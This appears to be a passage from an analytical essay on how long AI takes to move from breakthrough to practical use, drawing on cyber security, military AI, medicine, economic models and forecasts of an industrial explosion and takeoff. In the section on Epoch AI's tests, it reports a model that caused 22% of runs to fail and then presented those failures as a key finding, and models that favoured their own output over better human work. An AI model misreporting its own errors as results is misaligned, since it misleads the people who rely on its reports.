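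Repair was also slow before AI. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of PHP maintainers had known of a bug behind PHP2Shell for two years. Once a fix is written, every user still has to install it. US federal agencies had until October 29 to install the PHP fixes, five days after most of the known firewall break-ins. In the WordPress case, Wordfence's paying customers got protection on the day of disclosure, while users of its free version had to wait 30 days.

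An attacker needs only one flaw that works against one target, while defenders have to find the flaw, repair it and update every system that contains it. AI speeds up the search for flaws on both sides, so repairs and updates now take up a larger share of defenders' time. That could change if AI also becomes good at writing and testing repairs that maintainers will accept.

### How secrecy limits the record

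Maven fits the older military pattern, in which a force fields a new technology long before it learns to use it well. The cyber cases differ from all the earlier weapons in that attackers exploited a weakness within days or less of learning about it. Attackers already have computers and an internet connection, and their targets are online, so they have almost nothing to build. Some attackers apparently knew as much as the defenders before the fixes came out.

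Secrecy makes most of these dates uncertain. The Pentagon has kept Maven's budget classified, and the project has been exempt for years from journalists' requests for documents. Manson relied on hundreds of interviews, and Kraus wonders whether some of the people involved gave her a curated view. Hegseth's memo refers to further AI projects in classified annexes. A military or intelligence agency may therefore have used a method years before its first public appearance, which would make the true lag shorter than the recorded one.

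Secrecy can also hide failures. The operators in Somalia disconnected Maven in its first months, but the public learned this only years later, and other forces may have abandoned AI systems without any public report. Companies often don't disclose break-ins, and spying that is never detected can't be dated. Most of the military evidence is also American. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI in war, the official did not describe them.

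## Do the conditions for short lags hold for AI?

Most of the seven conditions hold for software work, but few hold for medicine or physical work. A capable enough AI could supply some of the missing conditions by fitting itself into organisations, though the best current models still need close supervision to do that.

### Seven conditions in three settings

The verdicts in the table apply to the core of each kind of work. The settings overlap; for example, a hospital's billing office has more in common with software work than with surgery.

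| Condition | Software work | Medicine and other regulated services | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of production already exist | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Few complements must change | Partly | No | No |
| One determined buyer pays | Partly | No | Partly |
| Several approaches run in parallel | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tests are quick and clear | Mostly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Users see the benefit | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
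| Rules and risk tolerance allow early use | Mostly | Rarely | Partly |

*Means of production.* A software company already has computers, and its staff can reach a new model over the internet. The price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year. Hospitals have computers too, but connecting a new tool to patient records can be a separate project. For physical work, someone has to build each machine. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987. Almost four decades later, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, few compared with all the cars in the city.

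*Complements.* A programmer can accept a suggested line of code without changing anything else, but once AI writes most of the code, the company has to reorganise how people check it. A hospital may have to change its records, staff training and rules about who is responsible for a mistake, and a warehouse may need a new layout before robots can work in it.

*A determined buyer.* No single buyer is backing AI the way the US government backed the atomic bomb. The AI companies come closest in software, because they pay for the computing power and use the coding tools themselves. In medicine, hospitals, insurers and patients share the costs, so whoever buys a tool may not be the one who saves money. Some physical uses have a committed backer. Armed forces buy drones, for example, and Google's parent company has funded Waymo for years.

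*Parallel approaches.* Many companies are competing in all three settings. But privacy rules can keep hospitals from sharing patient data, so what a developer learns in one hospital may not improve the tool in another.

Quick, clear tests are one condition for short lags, and AI meets it better in programming than in medicine or physical work. Programmers can often test code automatically within minutes, although code that passes may still be hard to maintain. Tests of medical software take longer and can mislead. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the internal tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. In physical work,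 such as driving, serious accidents are often too rare to show quickly whether an AI system is safe.

*Visible benefit.* Users can see a finished draft or a working program straight away, though they may misjudge how much time it saved them. A doctor sees the benefit at once when AI types up dictated notes, but the benefit of better diagnosis shows only across many patients, as with antisepsis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. That share may have grown in the two years since.

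*Rules and risk tolerance.* Software firms can accept some errors because they can usually correct them with an update, but banks and aircraft makers have to be more careful. Medical devices need a regulator's approval. The risk in physical work varies, since a factory can fence off a robot but a driverless car shares the road with everyone else.

Software work meets the two best-supported conditions for short lags, since the means of production already exist and users can see the benefit. This fits the short lags of coding assistants. Driverless cars have spread slowly despite having had parallel projects and a rich backer for more than a decade, which suggests that these advantages cannot make up for slow tests and the need to build vehicles.

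### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for slow diffusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from 2025. They distinguish three processes:

- *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* turns the methods into products.
- *Diffusion* spreads the products among users, and can require changes to firms, habits and laws.

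A sudden advance in AI methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy, because the processes between the two have their own speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, even if methods improve very quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety-critical uses move especially slowly. They compiled a list of about 50 systems that use data to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because a complex model's behaviour is harder to predict before it is in use. But agencies may also have kept the old formulas because complex models predict a person's future little better, so the list doesn't establish how much of the delay comes from caution.

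Their other main argument is that products improve through use. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but a driverless car has to learn partly on real roads, and each expansion has to be safe before the next can begin. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the two resulting delays: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while the system still has faults. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so systems may have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

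*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes a possible way around this. An AI that becomes extremely good at programming might develop general skills, such as planning, that carry over to work with little feedback. There is some precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that language models made it fairly easy to build a translation program. It is still unclear how far such skills carry over to work with few written records.

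Better AI may also speed up parts of a job that aren't causing the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that AI handles well, and that what remains slow is often held back by regulation or other outside constraints. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the problems this causes are well known.

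Radiology shows how forecasters can go wrong by considering only the technology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out in his World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. He doubts that this is because radiologists are still better than AI at some known task, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

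### Steam engines and four time scales

Jason Crawford, writing for Roots of Progress (2024), reaches a similar conclusion from the history of steam. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become widely used in factories, and about a hundred to become widely used in ships and trains. The early engine moved back and forth instead of turning a wheel, burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines, and was too heavy to move. Engineers had to solve each problem before the next use became possible. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, which had to wait for tractors with internal combustion engines.

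Railways at first increased the number of horses. Trains carried goods over long distances, but people still needed horses to reach the station. Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades, which would still be faster than industrialisation.

Part of the evidence in the essay is out of date. In 2024 Crawford pointed out that AI had little memory and could hardly plan or check facts. Models have improved at all of these in two years, whereas the steam engine took most of a century to go from pumping to transport. Crawford's point about redesigning whole systems is less affected, because it doesn't depend on how good the technology is.

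Brooks argues that forecasts go wrong when people confuse four time scales:

| Time scale | What happens | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A new idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype | An obscure idea becomes daily business news | Can be months |
| Deployment at scale | A well-engineered product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
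| Reshaping the economy | Widespread use changes how the economy works | More than 50 years |

If chatbot deployment began with ChatGPT in 2022, Brooks's figures would put mass use in the 2040s and a reshaped economy in the 2070s or later. The 2040s date is already wrong for simple use, since half of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by 2025. It could still be right for firms that need to rebuild their work around AI.

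Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They interpret the later date as including economic deployment, which would support a long gap between breakthrough and application. But both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The 69-year difference therefore probably reflects how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation" more than how long they expect diffusion to take.

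### Could AI do the work of integration?

Several commenters on Crawford's essay replied that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to do all the work of integrating them. A steam engine could not redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI could study a business, write the connecting software, train the staff and correct its own mistakes. One commenter described integration as a certain number of hours of skilled engineering, which AI could supply.

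Another commenter compared such an AI to an educated, enterprising immigrant, who looks for openings and learns on the job without anyone having to redesign the economy first. By this comparison, integration would take years, months or even weeks. The commenter thought this kind of AI would need a further breakthrough. A critic noted that most immigrants do not reach important positions within months, even if they find work quickly.

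The speed of adoption also depends on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. An illustrator may take years to learn new software, but a client can stop hiring illustrators in a day. One commenter had been getting quotes from artists for decorative capital letters on a website, and stopped the night an image generator became good enough. This was a small purchase that nobody else had to approve, whereas a hospital replacing a department would have to satisfy many more people.

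Suppose a new system needs 12 months of engineering at a software firm, plus one month for approval. If AI cuts the engineering to one month, the total falls from 13 months to two. At a hospital, the same engineering might come with six months of staff training and 18 months of trials and review, so the total would fall from 36 months to 25. To shorten this further, AI would have to speed up the training and trials too, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

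Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly in their guide that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies, so a slow start would fit either view.

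### What Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work

To integrate itself, an AI would have to find out where it could be useful, learn unwritten procedures, and notice its own mistakes. Epoch AI has tested some of these abilities by giving models the work its staff do. In October 2026, it tried six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

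*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They were better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An AI that makes such mistakes still needs someone to check all its work.

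An AI that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. It may also save less than 65% of the work, since a person has to find and repair the faults.

Epoch published a second round on November 17. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a serious weakness in a system that would have to judge whether its own integration had succeeded.

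These results come from one small organisation with demanding standards, and its staff were grading models that might replace them. The scores may also understate progress, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step, and Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks. If a model meets most of a task's requirements, a person still has to finish the job, but once it meets all of them, the person can hand the task over. Adoption for a particular task could therefore speed up abruptly after years of nearly adequate results.

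In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the Wharton professor Mollick (2026) is more favourable, calling the model "almost" artificial general intelligence. Mollick's definition covers most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but excludes physical work and dealing with other people. Integrating a new system involves a lot of dealing with other people, so a model could meet this definition and still depend on staff to get it adopted.

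### Why rapid progress can delay adoption

A firm may put off installing AI because it expects better AI soon. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. Full deployment starts earning at once, but the firm can't recover the installation cost. A pilot costs less and earns nothing, but the firm learns how to use AI. A firm that pilots or waits can see the next generation of models before deciding whether to deploy fully.

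In each period, a firm that is using AI gains

*A* × *k* × *m*

where *A* is the importance of the work, *k* is the firm's skill with AI and *m* is the quality of the AI. If quality later rises to *M*, a firm that has already deployed gets only part of the improvement. Its system works as if the quality were

*m* + *ρ*(*M* − *m*)

Here *ρ* is the share of the improvement that the firm can get without paying for installation again. It is close to 1 if the firm can easily swap in a new model, and close to 0 if the firm has built its systems around the old one.

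In Tewari's example, *A* and today's quality are both 1, the firm's skill is 0.8 and deployment costs 2. Suppose the firm expects quality to reach 1.8 but can capture only 20% of the improvement. Deploying now earns 0.8 in the first period. In the second, the system's quality is 1.16 and experience has raised the firm's skill to 1, so the firm earns 1.16, or 1.10 after a 5% discount. Deploying now therefore loses 0.10 overall (0.8 − 2 + 1.10).

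| Expected later quality | Share captured (*ρ*) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When the firm can capture only 20% of the improvement, faster expected progress makes all three choices more valuable, but it helps the pilot about five times as much as immediate deployment. The firm then does best to run a pilot now and deploy later. If it can capture 80% or 90%, it does best to deploy immediately. Greater uncertainty about future models also favours pilots and waiting, because the firm can still decide not to deploy if progress falls short of expectations.

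A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth the cost. Learning to measure the quality of AI's work will still be useful when the next model arrives, but learning the quirks of one model's interface may not be.

The model may help explain why many firms use AI but few report large effects. A firm running a pilot can truthfully report in a survey that it uses AI, even though its output has barely changed. But the same pattern would appear if firms had deployed AI fully and found it disappointing, so surveys would need to distinguish pilots from full deployments.

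Tewari chose the numbers for illustration, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Tewari also works at a firm that invests in AI and discloses a possible financial interest. The basic model leaves out competition, which would make delay more costly. It also doesn't let a firm that deploys early pay to replace its system later. In practice firms could, and if AI did most of the installation, replacement would be cheap and firms would have much less reason to wait. The effect should therefore be strongest while AI is improving quickly but still needs people to install it.

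### Which way rules push the lag

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The review adds a month to the lag if companies hold a model back for the whole period, and less if they do their own testing at the same time. A month hardly matters to a hospital that takes years to adopt a tool, but it matters more in cyber security, where attackers can act within hours. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, note that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Writing shortly before the order, they considered testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

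In a more forceful intervention, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Lawfare reported in October 2026. Anthropic restored them on July 1, so the direct delay was 19 days. The indirect effect could last longer, because firms now know that a model they depend on can be withdrawn suddenly. Some may delay deployment, while others may build systems that can switch between suppliers, which costs more at first but would let them adopt later models faster.

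The European Union has moved in the opposite direction by postponing its AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into some products that already need safety checks.

The postponement probably shortens the lag, because suppliers can sell these systems for another 12 to 16 months before they have to meet the new duties. But rules can encourage adoption by assuring buyers that a product is safe and making clear who is liable if it fails, so a cautious bank might wait until it knows which systems will comply. The postponement is too recent for data to show which effect is larger. It should make less difference in hospitals, because medical AI still has to meet the EU's existing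 rules for medical devices.

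## Could advanced AI shorten the wait for other technologies?

AI that could do the work of human researchers would probably shorten most application lags. It would save less time where the lag is mostly building, testing and waiting, because faster thinking does not by itself speed these up. Forecasts range from a modest speed-up to a century of technological progress in a decade. Much of the disagreement is about how much the physical work could be reduced by better thinking and, later, by robots.

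### How much of a lag is thinking?

A simple formula separates thinking from everything else:

new lag = *L* × [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

Here *L* is the old lag, *s* is the share of it spent on cognitive work such as calculation and design, and *k* is the factor by which AI speeds up that work. The rest takes as long as before.

The first bomb test came 79 months after the discovery of fission. Nobody has measured how much of that time was spent thinking, so suppose it was 30%. Thinking ten times as fast would have cut the lag to about 58 months, and instant thinking would have cut it to about 55. The table repeats the calculation for higher shares.

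| Share that is thinking (*s*) | Lag if thinking is ten times as fast | Lag if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58 months | 55 months |
| 0.6 | 36 months | 32 months |
| 0.9 | 15 months | 8 months |

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies this to research. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast saves less than 5%. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows progress in commercial aviation, where firms also have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, retrain pilots and replace expensive fleets. Even perfect AI would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

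Faster thinking saves time only when the rest of the project is waiting for it. In the bomb project, some of the thinking happened while the factories were being built, and speeding up that thinking would have saved no time. The right value of *s* may therefore be lower than the share of staff who were scientists would suggest.

But *s* is not fixed, because better thinking can also reduce the physical work. With better calculations, the project's leaders might have known which methods of separating uranium to drop, or the government might have agreed to pay for the project sooner. If AI had made the thinking ten times as fast and let engineers skip half of the building and testing, the lag would have been 79 × (0.35 + 0.03), or 30 months. Skipping half the physical work saves about 28 months, while making the thinking instant instead of ten times as fast saves only about two.

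Some experiments are hard to skip, though. Physicists at Los Alamos learned that their gun-type plutonium bomb would not work when they measured plutonium from a reactor, and they could not make those measurements until the reactor was built.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more flexible version of the formula. In his model, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

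[(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*^*b*]^(−1/*b*)

Here *s* is the share of research spending that goes on the tasks AI improves, and *b*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how strong the bottlenecks are. If *b* is 1, extra output from one task cannot make up for a shortage in another, and the result is Amdahl's law. If *b* is lower, researchers can partly compensate, for example by analysing each experiment more thoroughly when they can't run more.

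In the main example, Jones sets *b* at 0.5 and assumes that machines and other equipment account for a third of research spending. The table shows the largest possible speed-up when AI becomes infinitely good at different parts of the work.

| Work at which AI becomes infinitely good | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 times |
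| The same, plus a quarter of what people do | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of what people do | 225 times |

The last figure assumes that microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment also become infinitely productive. If half of the machine work stays as it is, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 18 instead of 225. He therefore expects very different results in different fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

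*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy (this is Charles Jones, a different economist). It calls the slowest tasks "weak links", because the scarcest task limits total output. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth in the paper's model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates are rough, since Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and used an AI research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past.

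### The case for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a detailed case for a much larger acceleration. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AI systems that developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power each one needed fell about tenfold and the supply of computing power grew 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly the same rate as AI effort.

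In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, technology advances more slowly than research effort grows, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, and because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Given both effects, they estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is far more than required. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

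The weak point is the allowance for experiments, which assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of them. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless thinking takes up at least 90% of the lag or the physical work also shrinks. If thinking takes up 30% of the lag, AI would have to cut the physical work to about a seventh of its original length, even if the thinking took no time.

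MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect this constraint to be weak. One is that overall progress depends on the average field, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine made none. That may be true, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for a new drug. A better reason is that AI would change how people experiment. It could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing and analysing the most useful experiments. It could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and direct human workers to run more of them in parallel. How much time this would save in a given field is unknown and can't be inferred from the 10,000-fold figure.

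MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine everything since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They do not expect people and institutions to speed up this much. In 2020, for example, US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

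### Trials that have to wait

Medicine is the clearest example of a slow step limiting the whole process. According to OpenAI, a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to go from research to approval, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. Even if AI made the earlier research instant, a new drug would still take about eight years. Trials have also become longer, from an average of 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018.

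Anthropic's Dario Amodei has speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, has an unusually good animal model, and about 84% of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet these trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people and take three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough participants to break a bone. They cost $500 million to $1 billion each, and only two drugs for the disease remain in late-stage development.

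Better drug design could still shorten the wait for a drug that works. About one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. A company that tested candidates one at a time would need ten attempts on average, but only two if half of them succeeded. In practice, companies test many drugs at once, so some of the saving would be in money instead of time. Teslo also argues that AI needs much more data from human trials to predict success this well. If so, its predictions can improve only as fast as trials produce that data.

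Researchers could avoid some of the waiting by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as bone density instead of fractures. But getting bone density accepted for this purpose took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about laboratory work. Based on the best results reported so far, it estimates that very advanced AI could speed up research by at most about 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. At those limits, a ten-year project that was 30% cognitive work and 70% physical work would take less than four months. But a robotic laboratory saves time largely by working around the clock and running many experiments at once, which doesn't shorten a long clinical trial.

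### Robots that build robots

In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more robots and factories, so physical production grows faster and faster. This could shorten the building part of a lag, which the formula so far has left unchanged. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, divides the process into three stages:

- AI directs human workers. Physical output might rise about tenfold as ordinary workers and firms approach the productivity of the best and more people move into manual work.
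- Robots replace the workers and make more robots. Their number doubles in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.
- Tiny machines build objects from the molecular scale up. Production might then double in days or weeks.

Forethought expects this to start later and go more slowly than rapid improvement in AI itself. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run millions of copies, whereas manufacturing robots would take years even with a perfect design.

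In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates the speed of the second stage from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If robots and computers did all the work and the economy reinvested all its output, Binder finds that physical production could double about once a year with 2017 methods. If the economy reinvested half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

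The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Most factories also take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, according to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. Commenters there argued that advanced computer chips could be the real bottleneck, because they are complex to make and the equipment has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, but accepted that the tables used in the analysis might not show a bottleneck within a larger industry.

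Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because those freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. Amdahl's law gives the same 20-fold limit when *s* is 0.95 and the machines work instantly. Binder therefore accepts the same kind of ceiling as Jones and Tonetti but expects AI to remove it much sooner.

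Binder also describes a few years of diffusion as a rounding error, because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for guessing a calendar date, but uncertainty about when AI arrives doesn't shorten the wait that follows. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

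### Estimating one technology at a time

General arguments about bottlenecks can't say how long a particular technology would take. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed a more specific approach:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, for example how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

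Researchers could then change the assumptions and see which ones matter. Epoch AI argues that estimates of economic growth are a poor substitute, because an economy a hundred times larger might or might not be able to build a starship. It is also wary of comparisons with living things. Forethought uses fruit fly populations, which can double in days, to suggest how fast robots might eventually multiply. Epoch AI accepts that this proves something physical can double that quickly, but considers it weak evidence about AI.

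To answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do, Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. A workable plan therefore gives an upper limit on the time needed. Failing to find a plan is weaker evidence that the technology would take longer, because the forecaster may have missed one. Physical limits, such as the energy needed to make a material, are more reliable because greater intelligence can't remove them.

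### A solar grid that doubles in weeks

Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this approach, Binder's study of solar power, *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. It is based on energy payback time, the time a system takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels replace the energy used to make them.

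Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder designed a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. The film absorbs sunlight with perovskites, crystals that can do this in layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made mainly from iron ore would store power for the night. The whole system, including cables to carry the power 1,000 kilometres, would have a payback time of 10.4 days.

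The factories need energy too, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to repay its share. Binder's figures for this system give

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

where *g* is the growth rate per day. The first term is the energy used to make the grid, and the second is the energy used to build the factories. Solving for *g* gives growth of about 5.4% a day. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time a little more.

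| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the grid | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Processing and construction time as well | 16 days |

Binder also tried shorter cables and versions without batteries, and added up to 12 days of transport delay at every step in the supply chain. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

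This result assumes that robot labour is abundant, factories run with almost no idle time, and perovskite cells, which have reached the required efficiency in laboratories, work at large scale. It also assumes that the batteries' catalyst, which researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, can last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the panels need, would run out at about 100 terawatts, between five and six times today's world power use. Iodine could also come from seawater, and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

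The estimate also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to multiply because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

The doubling time measures how fast the grid could grow once a first version works. It doesn't include the time needed to develop that version. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances but doesn't estimate how long AI would need to make them. If development took three years and produced a one-gigawatt pilot, reaching 18 terawatts, roughly today's world power use, would take about 14 more doublings, or seven and a half months at 16 days each. Most of the wait would then be for development and testing.

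### Would a design drawn up now save time later?

Binder used Anthropic's Claude models to develop parts of the design and estimate the size of the factories. If current AI can help one researcher do this, much more advanced AI could probably redo the work almost immediately. Designs made in advance saved little time in most of the historical cases, and advanced AI would make the saving even smaller.

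In the fission example, with *s* at 0.3, thinking takes about 24 of the 79 months. Suppose someone has already done half of that thinking. This early work saves about six months if AI doubles the speed of thinking, about five weeks if AI makes it ten times as fast, and less than four days if AI makes it 100 times as fast. Finishing six months of building or testing in advance would save six months at any of these speeds, as long as the rest of the project was waiting for it.

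The most useful preparation is therefore work that takes time no matter how clever the researcher is. People could collect long-term health data, test how materials age outdoors or reform slow approval processes. General data are more likely to stay useful than tests of one design, because AI might replace that design with one that needs new tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that some agreements, such as those on sharing power, are only feasible before AI starts to advance very quickly.

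A design can still help by showing which measurements to start now. Binder's design, for example, depends on whether a cheap catalyst can last a year. A design may also persuade a government to act, as Britain's MAUD report did for the atomic bomb. And a published design saves more time for people with weaker AI, who would take longer to work it out themselves. That is useful for a cheap solar panel but dangerous for a biological weapon, which is also among the technologies Epoch AI wants forecasters to study.

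## What do application lags imply for the speed of takeoff?

Application lags slow AI's effects on the economy much more than they slow AI research. AI could therefore improve quickly while most firms still worked much as before, so governments would get less warning. Whether one developer or country gained decisive power would depend more on how its lag compared with its rivals' lags than on how long its own lag was.

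### Three claims about speed

People who predict a fast takeoff may mean any of three things:

- AI improves quickly.
- The economy changes quickly.
- One company or country quickly gains so much power that nobody can effectively oppose it.

Rapid AI progress, rapid economic change and one company getting ahead could each happen without the others. AI might go from human level to far beyond it within a year, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff, and hospitals might still take another 20 years to make full use of it. The economy could also change quickly without better AI, if firms learned to use what they already have. And if several companies reached every new capability within weeks of each other, AI and the economy could both change quickly without any company getting ahead.

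### AI research is the first application

A laboratory's own researchers are usually the first to use its new models. They can start before the public release, they already have the computers, and much of their work is writing and testing code. Little else has to change for them to put a new model to use, so the lag should be short.

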